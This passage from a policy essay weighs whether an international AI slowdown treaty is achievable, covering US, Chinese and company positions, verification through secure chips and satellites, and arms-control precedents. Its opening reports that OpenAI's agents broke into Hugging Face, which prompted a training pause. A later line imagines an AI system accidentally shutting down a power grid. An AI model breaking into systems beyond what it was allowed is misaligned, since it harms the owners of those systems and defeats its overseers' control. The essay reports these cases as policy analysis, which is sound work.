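The letter came out a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's Sam Altman, a leading advocate of rapid progress, then said in a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." He also said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The break-in seems to have changed at least one company leader's position.

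President Trump's position did not change in the same way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote him saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China. They also cite a New York Times article of 14 September, whose headline reported him as saying that reining in AI took only a smart president. In that context, his wish to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" more likely meant leaving the companies alone than imposing a freeze. The "joint guardrails" he announced in November have no published content.

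Beijing has no known published position on slowing AI development. Xi has called for human control of AI, and Chinese officials reportedly suspected that a slowdown would be a way of holding their companies back. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but their judgment is not a Chinese commitment.

Vice President JD Vance gave a different reason for American reluctance in 2025. In an interview quoted by Cankaya and colleagues, he was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Better verification could answer Vance's objection, but it would not persuade a president who wants to win.

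### Is a strong draft worth preparing?

Supporters of preparing a strong draft argue that a bad enough incident could change what governments want. Finke notes that fear of nuclear war led states to accept international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had seemed an extraordinary intrusion. However, the treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, and the superpowers kept their arsenals. The example shows that fear can make states accept inspectors, but not that it makes the leading rivals accept them for themselves.

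The case for starting work on instruments is stronger, because delay makes the job harder. By Ansari's figures, secure chips could take between five and a half and eight years to develop and spread. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 240 after five and a half years and about 15 after eight. The trend may not last that long, but even two more years of it would cut the number to about 11,000 chips, close to the size of the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. The satellites and factory sensors behind the missile agreements of 1972 and 1987 also took years to develop.

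A shock might also speed up the race. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI power is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could believe it had a good chance of winning a war. They also warn that rapid progress could give one country a decisive lead. If an AI system accidentally shut down a power grid, some officials would want to ban such systems, while others would want their own. In 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model helped revive talks with Beijing, but Washington still moved to tighten its chip controls that November.

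An ambitious draft could also make modest measures harder to agree on. The hotline stalled while it was tied to general disarmament, and India refused regular contacts with Pakistan because it feared they would lead to inspections. Chinese officials who read MIRI's proposed stages might see advance notice of training runs as the first step towards foreign inspections. Scher and colleagues expect that in practice separate agreements would cover different parts of their plan. Putting the modest measures in separate documents, with no promise of a next stage, would reduce this risk.

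The United States also has more to lose from a limit, because it is ahead. Finke puts its lead over China at about seven months, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up that lead. American companies could keep running their existing models, but they could no longer stay ahead by training larger ones. A gentler limit that preserved the American lead would put China at a disadvantage instead, and Beijing would see it much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan when only the United States had the bomb.
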